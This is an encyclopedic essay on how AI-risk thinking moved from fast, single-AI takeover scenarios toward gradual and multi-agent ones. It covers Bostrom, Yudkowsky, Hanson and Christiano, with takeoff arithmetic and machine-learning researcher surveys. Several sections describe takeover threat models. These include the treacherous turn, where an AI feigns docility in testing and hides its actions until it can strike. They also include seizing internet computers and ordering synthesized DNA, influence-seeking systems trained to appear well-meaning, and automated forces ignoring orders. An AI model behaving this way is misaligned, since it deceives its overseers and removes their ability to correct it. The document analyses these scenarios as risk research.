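# The decline of fast-takeoff and single-AI takeover scenarios after large language models

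## The fast-takeoff and single-AI takeover scenarios

In research on artificial intelligence (AI) risk, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff, also called a hard takeoff or "foom", would last days to months, too short a time for society to respond. For years, the standard account of how AI might end in catastrophe combined a fast takeoff with a takeover by a single system, which would improve itself, leave every rival behind and seize control of the world. Large language models are AI systems that learn mainly by predicting text and are then trained further to answer, reason and act. As they spread, specialists came to talk less about the fast-takeoff scenario and more about gradual change, many competing AI systems and a slow loss of human control. They may have changed their minds because of evidence, or chatbots may simply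 have turned their attention to more immediate concerns. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what the older scenario claimed.

### From Good to Bostrom

The central idea dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

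Good's short argument leaves open whether the explosion would take an afternoon or a century, and whether it would involve one machine or thousands. Later writers filled these gaps, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog in late 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the whole exchange. At the live debate, Yudkowsky summed up the course of events he expected with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team, much like the AI teams of the day, finds some deep new insights, combines them with published work, and builds a program clever enough to reprogram itself, which leads to the explosion.

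The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the scenario its most careful form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's version begins with a "seed AI", a program that can improve its own intelligence but at first depends on human programmers for most of the work. At some point it becomes better at AI design than they are, and its ability grows rapidly. It then makes plans in secret, pretending to be docile while it gathers money, computers and human helpers. Once nobody can stop it, it acts openly. Bostrom borrowed one illustration from Yudkowsky: the AI works out how to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and persuades a gullible person to mix the vials that arrive by courier, producing a first, crude form of nanotechnology. Bostrom warned readers not to focus on such details, since a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any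 people can think of.

### Four claims in one story

Most readers met this as a single story, but it contains four separate claims. The takeoff is fast. It is local, meaning that one project or system pulls far ahead of all the others. Recursive self-improvement drives it: AI improves AI, and each improvement makes the next one easier or quicker. And one agent ends in control, as what Bostrom called a singleton, a single decision-maker with no rival able to challenge it. (A singleton need not be a machine. A world government would qualify, and so would a set of global norms with real powers of enforcement.)

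Self-improvement, fast takeoff, a single leading project and takeover are separate claims, and any one of them can be true while the rest are false. People combined them because each makes the next more likely. Self-improvement is the main reason to expect a fast takeoff. A fast takeoff makes it unlikely that two projects will take off at the same time, and a project with no competitor has the best chance of taking control.

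Bostrom imagined a system that understands text about as well as a ten-year-old but reads at machine speed, and so masters the Library of Congress within weeks. Its ability would rise sharply without it redesigning any part of itself. If a dozen firms switched on such systems in the same month, the world would have a fast takeoff without self-improvement, a clear leader or anyone in charge.

An advantage can stay local without being gained quickly. By Bostrom's account, China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years. That enormous lead did not arrive suddenly, and it did not give China control of the world.

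Hanson's example of self-improvement on its own was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who set out in 1962 to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed an audience in San Francisco hypertext, video conferencing and the first computer mouse they had seen. The team's tools did help it improve its tools, but the effect was weak. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

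Lastly, an AI does not need a takeoff to gain control. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, a participant imagined a share-trading program that arranges its investments so that switching it off would ruin many powerful institutions, while leaving it on keeps them rich. Its control would grow with its holdings, and it would not need general intelligence, let alone an intelligence explosion.

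So someone who concludes that takeoff will be gradual has given up one of the four claims. They would need separate arguments to give up the other three.

### Why growth might explode

Bostrom compressed the case for speed into one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into making a system smarter, whether from the project's staff, the outside world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or how much effort each further gain takes. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and Bostrom offered the expression as qualitative, but invented units can still show how it behaves. In the example that follows, the human baseline is 1, time is in years, and recalcitrance is fixed at 1 for now.

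Suppose first that people do all the work and their effort never changes. Intelligence then grows linearly by one unit a year, so after *t* years it is 1 + *t*, which gives 2 after one year and 11 after ten.

If the system does the work itself, with effort proportional to its intelligence, its intelligence grows at a rate equal to its current level, like a bank balance earning compound interest. The solution is the exponential *e* to the power *t*, so intelligence doubles at a constant pace, about every eight months.

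In the last case, effort rises faster than intelligence. A smarter system might also earn the money to run more copies of itself, so both the quality and the quantity of its research increase. If effort grows as the square of intelligence, the solution is 1/(1 − *t*). The first doubling takes six months, the next takes three, and the one after that takes six weeks. Infinitely many doublings fit inside a single year, which mathematicians call a blow-up in finite time.

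| Time since the human baseline | Constant effort | Effort proportional to intelligence | Effort proportional to intelligence squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 months | 1.75 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 12 months | 2 | 2.7 | no finite value |
| Time to reach 1,000 | 999 years | 6.9 years | about 9 hours short of a year |

An equation that blows up to infinite intelligence fails at some point because any real machine runs into physical limits. The worry is about how far above human level those limits lie.

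Falling recalcitrance can have the same effect as rising effort. In Bostrom's worked example, human effort at first doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to that capacity. Once the system reaches what Bostrom called the crossover, the point beyond which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, the next doubling takes seven and a half months. Just under 18 months after the crossover, the system has grown a thousandfold, and at 18 months the equation gives it infinite capacity. Much of this speed comes from the assumption that every doubling halves the difficulty of the next one. If recalcitrance instead rises as the square root of intelligence, a system that devotes all its intelligence to improving itself is still undergoing recursive self-improvement, but a thousandfold gain takes about 61 years in the units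 of the table, which would hardly count as an explosion.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that when a system's output feeds back into its own design, the process should either peter out or go foom, and that a smooth, gentle takeoff would need a law of diminishing returns that was exactly right. The arithmetic supports part of this, because steady exponential growth lies on the boundary between growth that slows down and growth that blows up. But the square-root case neither peters out nor explodes. The shape of a curve also doesn't determine its speed. An exponential that doubles every day would be a fast takeoff, and a curve headed for a blow-up could take a century to get there.

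The distance to the crossover matters at least as much. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* breaks Bostrom's argument into ten steps and calls one the most controversial, the claim that a high ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance will produce explosive growth even before the crossover, or else that the crossover is close. In its example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives sooner by about that much. To reach the crossover, a project would have to supply most of what its own work depends on, and few organisations come close. Bostrom was right that a promising system would attract money and talent, but the guide's writer remarked in the discussion that promising projects attract effort all the time without any of them coming to rival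 the rest of the world.

### Why a sudden jump mattered

The curves above are all smooth, but the scenario's defenders also gave reasons to expect a discontinuity, a sudden jump in capability far above the earlier trend. Yudkowsky described an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet, and the extra computing power makes its improvement explosive, as adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction. Yudkowsky also saw human evolution as weak evidence that general intelligence might have a threshold, since human and chimpanzee brains differ little in gross anatomy but humans and chimpanzees differ enormously in what they can do. Bostrom added that programmers might lack one key insight for years while they got everything else working, so that the finished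 system would leap from below human level to far above it.

Some of these jumps can happen only if the AI has left easy gains untouched until it reaches human level. The first commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why a machine that could read at great speed would not have already read most of the internet on its way to becoming that clever, as language models later did. The same doubt applies to spare hardware. If more computers help and are cheap, the project will probably have bought them earlier.

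Three other parts of the scenario depended on the jump in capability. One was the decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world. Bostrom examined six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb and the satellite launcher, and found that the leading power was between about one month and about 60 months ahead of the next. Even a one-month lead would let the leading project finish a takeoff lasting days before its nearest rival began, but a five-year lead might matter little if takeoff lasted decades.

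Another was the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel successfully. A badly motivated system that understood its situation would cooperate during testing in order to be released, so its good behavior would not predict what it did later. In a gradual takeoff, some weaker or clumsier system would probably rebel too early and fail publicly, which would warn people of the danger. There would be no such warning if a system jumped from being too weak to rebel to being too strong to stop.

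These scenarios implied that people had to get alignment, making an AI pursue what its makers intend, right the first time. Engineers normally learn from accidents, but Bostrom pointed out that a failure of this kind can happen at most once, because it removes the chance to try again. If capabilities jump, the first system that can do fatal harm may also differ so much from everything tested before it that earlier successes are weak evidence that it is aligned.

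The single-AI takeover scenario was easier to defend with a sudden jump in capability, but it did not require one. Bostrom worked through a year-long takeoff in which the leading project starts six months ahead of its rival. It takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, so the leader finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. This gives it a decisive advantage without a fast takeoff, which Bostrom defined as lasting minutes to days. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that his argument would still hold if a foom lasted two years. Hanson answered that if the AI was visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. His reply makes the scenario depend on secrecy, a premise the faster version did not need because others would have had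 no time to intervene.

### Hanson's economy of many systems

Hanson agreed that machines would eventually do most of society's thinking, and that growth might then speed up dramatically. Yudkowsky understood Hanson's estimate, based on past changes in growth rates, to be that the world economy would double every month. Hanson disputed how local this growth would be. At Jane Street, he argued against the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had.

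Hanson opened his argument in 2008 with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to take a set of tools that improve one another and refine them in private, over many rounds, until it can undersell most industries on Earth. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Engelbart came closest to trying it, and he understood computers better than almost anyone alive, but he got nowhere near that goal. Hanson's explanation was that good tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, which a company working in private lacks.

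Hanson thought history supported the same conclusion. The arrival of humans, farming and industry each greatly raised the growth rate of the world economy. Early humans displaced their rivals. Farming spread about half by farmers taking land and half by their neighbours copying them and intermarrying. Industry gave northern Europe a large advantage, but the leading places still needed one another's goods, and others could imitate them. Hanson thought the gap between leaders and the rest had narrowed mainly because information leaked far more easily. He also listed conditions that determine how far a winner gets ahead, such as whether quality depends on a few crucial choices or many small ones, and whether competitors share standards or own stakes in each other.

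In the future he thought most likely, many systems improve together, specialising and trading with each other. Growth accelerates across the whole economy rather than within a single system, on a curve like today's but with a shorter doubling time. He expected software copies of human brains to arrive before hand-built AI, and people to hold a shrinking share of a rapidly growing economy.

Hanson contrasted this with what he took to be Yudkowsky's claim of growth from unimportance to world domination in about a week. He put that growth at over twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings, which works out to a doubling about every three hours. Yudkowsky rejected the figure. He proposed some number of years to reach a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude by the invention of nanotechnology, with more to follow. His version allows for years of unremarkable progress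 before explosive growth begins, which matters when testing the scenario against the record.

Yudkowsky based his case for locality on the state of AI research at the time. Each project wrote its own code to its own design, and one program could make almost no use of what another had learned. At the live debate he compared AI projects to species, which share genes only among themselves. Improvements would therefore stay within the project that made them, and the gains would compound inside a single system. He added that even if AI systems did learn to trade improvements, humans could not join in because their brains cannot be upgraded. They would be like a country in which no one can invest, so Hanson's economy might leave them behind just as a singleton would.

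This last point has held up better than the comparison with species, which described one field in one decade and could go out of date. Hanson's side of the argument also lasted longer than his forecast about brain copies. The blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 for a version suited to machine learning.

### Evidence, salience and attention

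Suppose a specialist who expected a fast, local takeoff in 2014 now expects a gradual one. How far evidence should have moved that person depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. If the specialist began at even odds and then saw something three times as probable in a gradual world as in a fast one, the odds should shift to three to one in favor of a gradual takeoff, and the probability of a fast one should fall from 50% to 25%. An observation equally probable in both worlds should change nothing. Years of steady progress are strong evidence against a version of the fast scenario in which AI stays feeble until a basement team finds the missing insight, but much weaker evidence against the version in Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson, which already included years of ordinary progress.

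Good, who started this line of thinking, was a Bayesian who applied probability even to religion. According to Gizmodo, he gave the existence of God a small positive probability because no evidence could have raised a probability of zero. Yudkowsky used similar arithmetic to explain why he and Hanson still disagreed. In his example, someone thinks their own argument favours a conclusion by forty to one but discounts it to four to one for possible bias. A listener who suspects more bias discounts it to two to one.

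Salience is how readily something comes to mind, whatever its probability. A chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use every day is much more salient than a hypothetical program built in a basement. If specialists came to expect AI systems that resemble chatbots merely because chatbots were familiar, they changed their views without evidence that favored the new view over the old one, though the new view could still be correct.

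People can also change what they discuss without changing what they believe. Hanson separated the two at Jane Street, where he called Yudkowsky's scenario "a small chance that's worth looking into and protecting against" and was glad to have people working on it. Conversely, a researcher may think a sudden takeover is exactly as likely as before but stop writing about it, because researchers can run experiments on language models now and can't run any on the takeover. Counts of papers and conference talks would then fall even though belief had not. Finding out whether belief fell too requires asking people for their probabilities, preferably the same people more than once.

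## The gradual and multi-agent scenarios that gained ground

The main alternatives to the fast, single-AI scenario predate ChatGPT's public release in November 2022. Christiano published his case for a gradual takeoff in 2018, and two accounts of a future with many AI systems followed in 2019. Later writers added scenarios in which fairly ordinary AI weakens society over many years. These writers rejected different parts of the older scenario, and some still included an AI takeover in their own.

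### Christiano's test

Christiano, then at OpenAI, published the essay *Takeoff Speeds* in February 2018. He replaced the loose terms "fast" and "slow" with a test based on world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, or just under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% growth a year, and doubling in one requires 100%. Christiano expected the economy to spend several years growing at the middle rate. In his fast scenario, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

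An economy can pass this test and still grow explosively. If world output followed the curve from the previous section that reaches infinity in a finite time, and that point were eight years away, output would double in the first four years, again in the next two, again in the year after that, and again in the following six months. The four-year doubling would end two years before the one-year doubling began, so Christiano would call this a slow takeoff. On Bostrom's scale, which the research group AI Impacts compared with Christiano's test, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one lasts months or years. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow can therefore be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

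Christiano starts from the premises that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would have almost as large an effect. If someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, he reasoned, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much for an AI that could merely transform the world, because its owners would enjoy six months of enormous profits. Similarly, a rival could have spent less at an earlier date, gained a smaller military lead, and used it to seize the stronger project before it was finished.

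Anyone who expects a fast takeoff needs a reason why systems slightly weaker than the one that takes off would be nearly useless. Christiano examined nine such reasons and thought the best was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky had used in 2008. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* illustrates the argument's strength by applying the evolutionary timescale to AI. About seven million years separate chimpanzees from humans, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. The same share of the history of AI research, counted from 1955, is about one year. If AI followed that pattern, a system too limited to affect the economy much would precede a human-level system by only about a year.

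Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a few changes could greatly improve their ability at both. AI developers select for usefulness from the start and would find any easy gains early. The essay draws a comparison with a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would jump once someone noticed, but few companies interested in profit leave such a gap for years.

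Christiano's label "slow takeoff" has caused confusion ever since, because it describes a scenario in which AI has a large effect sooner than it would in a fast takeoff. Weaker AI would transform the world before superintelligence exists, and might even bring superintelligence sooner by speeding up research. The blog post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024) argues for words such as "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

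### Yudkowsky's replies

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in a chat channel, and Christiano joined him that evening (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky first objected to the claim that slow takeoff means more impact sooner. He pointed out that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects later, counting from the present. Christiano's "sooner" means longer before superintelligence becomes reachable, and people who disagree about takeoff also disagree about when that will be.

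Yudkowsky also denied that the essay described his view. He expected growth of about 5% a year, not 3,000%, and then for everyone to die within seconds. He argued that having AI design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would change little, because design was never what delayed vaccines. Similarly, building more houses would make countries richer, but the law already prevents it and would stop AI from building them too. He thought only a system strong enough to bypass regulators would change the economic trend.

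He accepted that weaker systems would come first but thought this implied little about their effects. Bitcoin, he suggested, had no forerunner with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting level after ten thousand generations, but if the multiplier is 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. Similarly, a mediocre self-improver might precede a great one by a month, or by an hour. He thought there was another threshold in an AI's ability to hide what it is doing, since an AI that can hide 95% of it has good reason to behave until it is certain it can hide everything, at which point it has good reason to strike.

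Christiano often argued from rates of progress that recursive self-improvement would have a long, visible early stage. At some point, AI would double the productivity of the whole research system, including the people in it. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was improving about as quickly as they were, so the next doubling of its impact would take about a year rather than weeks. The doublings after that could take six months, then three.

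He also described the world leading up to that point. People would have bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, and these would speed up programming a great deal before the end. Google might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, in an industry that had invested trillions. In 2021 he estimated that the world spent closer to $10 billion a year on AI research. Yudkowsky said that investment and revenue in the trillions sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, though he wanted something earlier to bet on.

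Christiano was less certain of a gradual takeoff than his role in the debate suggests. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* puts his probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if, for reasons unrelated to AI's ability, people could not or would not use it to speed up AI research, and then one day changed their minds.

The exchange exposed a weakness in the output test. If regulators held growth near its usual rate while AI ability rose smoothly in private, the outcome would count as a fast takeoff even though the technology had not advanced suddenly. Christiano's case is stronger as a claim about ability, and Yudkowsky's examples are weaker evidence against that claim than they seem. The nuclear pile shows that smooth causes can have abrupt effects, but we can't use it to estimate how close an AI that is mediocre at improving itself would be to one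 that is great at it. Christiano and Yudkowsky never settled that question.

### Drexler's services

The argument about speed applies whether there is one AI or thousands. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, addressed how many AIs there might be in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in January 2019. He called his alternative Comprehensive AI Services.

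Drexler started from how people make AI systems. Developers choose a design, gather data, train a model, test it and adapt it to some use. AI can take over these tasks one at a time. As it does, research speeds up and produces better tools for further research. AI then improves AI without any single program rewriting itself. The gains go into a common stock of methods and components, which developers use to make particular products, such as a translator or a program that looks for errors in other programs.

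Each product has a limited job, with limited time and computing power to do it. A translation system can be better than any human translator without having plans for the world. Drexler's services become comprehensive when they include developing new services, because the collection can then learn to do anything a general intelligence could. This generality comes from the development process, which doesn't require Bostrom's seed AI.

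Customers may, however, prefer one system that runs a project for months to forty services that a manager has to coordinate, and a system that pursues a goal for that long begins to resemble the agent Bostrom feared. Drexler argued that if people built such an agent, it would arrive in a world that already had highly capable services, which they could use to watch it and defend themselves. His optimism therefore depends on the services arriving first and on people using them for defense, and competition between companies might prevent either.

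### Two ways for many systems to fail

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (March 2019) describes two ways a world of many AI systems could still end badly, one gradual and one sudden. He thought failure would probably not match the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

The "whimper" scenario comes from the gap between what people can measure and what they care about. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob find out whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants is much harder, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help worked. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so society becomes very good at reaching measurable goals and only somewhat better at reaching goals that are hard to measure. Police make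 the public feel safer, eventually by hiding their own failures and suppressing complaints. Investors grow richer on paper while their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money changes the world.

For a while people notice these problems and correct the measurements. Later the systems become too complicated for anyone to correct by reasoning, so people use trial and error for the corrections too, which requires another measurement. Some states sharply slow their adoption of AI and fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong, since most of them really are getting richer. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

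The bang originates in training, where developers search through huge numbers of policies, meaning patterns of behavior a model could learn, and keep those that perform well. Once models understand the world well enough, a policy that seeks influence will also perform well, because performing well gains a model influence. If developers then reward systems that seem well-meaning, the best strategy for every system is to seem well-meaning. For years these systems do useful work across the economy. Occasionally one fails openly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. If people handle the small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that could serve as a warning.

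In one scenario, society eventually relies so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many of them failed together. During a war or a serious cyberattack, a few stop following instructions, and the disruption causes others to fail too. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and the automated forces do not carry it out.

Christiano said in the post that a fast enough takeoff would bring his expectations closer to the stereotype. Some readers still took his stories for a mild alternative to it. Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, objected in the comments that the wording misled people about how the stories end, with AI systems in control of military force that people cannot overcome. He cited a Vox article that had missed this. Christiano agreed that "lots of obvious destruction" had been an understatement. He expected a robot takeover soon after people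 lost the ability to steer, perhaps within about a year. He had focused on the earlier stage because people could still do something then. His median expectation was that they would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Shulman doubted that the slow decline of the "whimper" scenario could last. If people still had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to improve the rest and undo the damage, and if they no longer could, they would soon lose everything. On that view, the decline would soon end in either recovery or total loss, so it is less of an alternative to takeover than it looks. Christiano also continued to discuss takeover, and in a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he placed it in a world where very few humans understand the most important domains.

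### How much had changed by 2020

Within a few months, Tom Adamczewski, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, examined this shift in *A Shift in Arguments for AI Risk* (2019). He found that Bostrom's book had combined a focus on alignment, an assumption of discontinuity and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe was likely. In newer arguments, Christiano and Katja Grace of AI Impacts kept the focus on alignment but dropped the assumption of discontinuity. Other writers worried about misuse of AI, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values, none of which requires a sudden jump or a misaligned system.

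Adamczewski thought that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old ones, and that the risks unrelated to alignment were rarely existential in scale. He also found it hard to tell which arguments motivated which people. One reader of his summary noted that a decisive strategic advantage depends on how far the strongest AI is ahead of the next strongest, while the gradual scenarios depend on the gap between AI systems and people. Another suggested that nobody might have changed their mind, since some people already feared misuse in 2010 and the field had since expanded to include them.

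The philosopher Will MacAskill went further on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, saying that many of the most prominent people no longer pushed Bostrom's arguments. Sammy Martin disputed this in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020), arguing that researchers had lost confidence in a discontinuity but kept most of the rest of Bostrom's case. The old argument showed that an AI at human level in every relevant ability could improve itself very quickly. Progress must therefore be fast by that point, but the argument leaves open how it speeds up before then. Christiano had said on the same podcast that safety researchers roughly agreed about what would happen at human level and disagreed mainly about the period before it.

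Martin also asked when technologies do advance suddenly. Guns improved gradually over centuries. Aircraft arrived suddenly, largely because so few people were working on them that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly despite an enormous effort, because a chain reaction does not happen until every part is in place. If AI is as valuable as everyone in the debate expects, too many people will work on it for the aircraft pattern to apply, so anyone who expects a sudden advance has to argue that intelligence, like fission, requires every part to be in place before it works.

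Martin was right that the idea of an intelligence explosion had survived. But as Adamczewski noted, the arguments for a lone winner, a treacherous turn and a single chance at alignment had all depended on a discontinuity. Researchers who now thought a discontinuity less likely needed new arguments for these ideas, and "we have only lost some confidence" understates the loss. Neither writer measured how many people held each view, and MacAskill admitted he had no idea how common each was.

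All these works appeared before mid-2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. Public chatbots therefore cannot have prompted the works, although they may later have brought them readers.

### Collapse by accumulation

Some of the work after ChatGPT moved further from the single-AI takeover scenario. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system turning the world's resources to its own goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

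In the superintelligence scenario, one system reaches every part of society at once, and each resource it gains makes it harder to stop. In the accumulative scenario, many ordinary systems each damage one area, and the damage in one area makes the others more fragile. Kasirzadeh illustrated this with a story set in 2040. Fabricated media have ruined public debate, criminals break into homes through connected appliances, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people who trust no source of information cannot organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

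No AI in this scenario seeks power or ends up with it. The weakening is gradual, but the collapse that follows is about as sudden as anything Bostrom describes.

Kasirzadeh considered the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity losing its future. She replied that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local crisis can become a global one, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now spread, but the world's economies kept working, so it is poor evidence that the damage is irreversible, as it must be in an existential catastrophe. Her proposals for government are easier to accept. She proposed central control of the most advanced AI for decisive risk, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and many bodies for accumulative risk that each watch one sector and share what they see, as financial regulators do.

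### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a catastrophe that happens without a sudden collapse. It argues that institutions serve people partly because voters and customers deliberately steer them, to some extent. But states and companies have also needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, that reason disappears.

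In the philosopher Petr Jedlička's summary of this scenario, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), AI first replaces people's labor and then their part in economic decisions. In culture, material made by AI displaces what people make and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, AI comes to administer an effective state that citizens no longer influence.

These losses reinforce one another. Today people who are losing influence in one area can use their influence in another, for instance by voting for laws that restrain employers. But a government that draws its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to those voters, and voters who take their opinions from AI may not ask for such laws. The process can continue without deception or a seizure of power, and even if every AI does what its owner asks, because each manager or minister who hands a decision to a better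 decision-maker is acting sensibly.

The scenario is weakest on ownership, because people would still own the companies and hold the offices, and obedient AI would help them use that authority. For the scenario to work, owners and governments that used their authority to benefit ordinary people would have to lose out to their competitors. That may happen between rival companies or states, but this is a claim about competition more than about AI, and agreements among the rivals could change the outcome.

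### Normal technology, and societies that fight back

Christiano's gradual takeoff still ended in an explosion. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rejected that ending in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the best-known statement of the view that there will be no fast takeoff of any kind. They used "normal" to describe even technologies like electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades.

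Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and adopting those products. Methods can advance quickly. Products take longer, because a system that does well in tests often fails in use, and safety rules rightly slow its spread in fields such as medicine. Adoption takes longest, since organisations have to rearrange their work. Factory owners needed decades to profit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that superintelligence was a useful idea. They expected AI to be little better at forecasting world events or persuading people than trained humans who have good tools of their own. They thought people would stay in charge and spend more and more of their work supervising AI.

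Yudkowsky had relied on some of the same facts in 2021. He too expected regulators and habits to delay AI's effects on the economy for years, and he concluded that the world would look ordinary until the day it ended. The dispute is therefore more about whether an AI system has to be adopted before it can be dangerous than about how quickly people adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about adoption covers products that people choose to use. It doesn't cover an AI company that uses AI in its own research, which needs no outside customers, or a system that acts without permission. For these cases they have to rely on their other claims, about the limits of intelligence and the strength of human control, which the history of electricity supports much less.

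Jedlička's paper, which appeared in August 2026, also concerns how societies absorb technology, but it criticizes the gradual scenarios. He objected that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse, so people in their scenarios look on as society slides toward disaster. Workers have often resisted new technology. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed the machines that threatened their living, and farm laborers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Europe, China and the United States also have different laws and institutions, so AI will spread through them at different speeds. Jedlička coined the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by people's expectation of transformative AI, perhaps before the AI exists. Such a break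 might redirect the technology or stop it.

Jedlička's examples are better evidence that unrest would disrupt the transition than that it would change the outcome. He acknowledged that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and mechanisation continued. Kulveit and colleagues had considered revolt and expected security forces strengthened by AI to contain it. Christiano's "whimper" scenario already included popular movements for reform and states that slowed AI down, and he had explained why he thought they would fail. The criticism is stronger against Kasirzadeh's scenario, which requires years of mounting harm with no effective response. Jedlička accepted that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that an AI could still attempt a takeover in the meantime.

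## What surveys and writings show about the change

By 2020, there were several alternatives to the fast, single-AI scenario. Whether and when people changed their minds depends on the group. Machine-learning researchers gave almost the same answers about an intelligence explosion after ChatGPT as before it. Specialists in AI risk are a much smaller group, and most of those who answered a survey in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, had already lowered their estimate of the chance of a takeover by a single AI. The wider public didn't hear much about AI takeover until 2023.

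### Machine-learning researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning venues, changing the wording of its questions very little. It asks them how likely it is that a version of Good's argument is broadly correct, and they choose one of five probability ranges. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

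In 2016, 51% of them put that chance at about even or higher. The share was 54% in the summer of 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and 53% in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). (The percentages in the original report on the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), add up to 50%, a difference that looks like rounding.)

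| | 2016 | Mid-2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Publication venues | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Explosion argument at least about even | 51% | 54% | 53% |
| Explosion argument likely or quite likely | 29% | 33% | 29% |
| Median chance of a dramatic speed-up in technology within 2 years of human-level AI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
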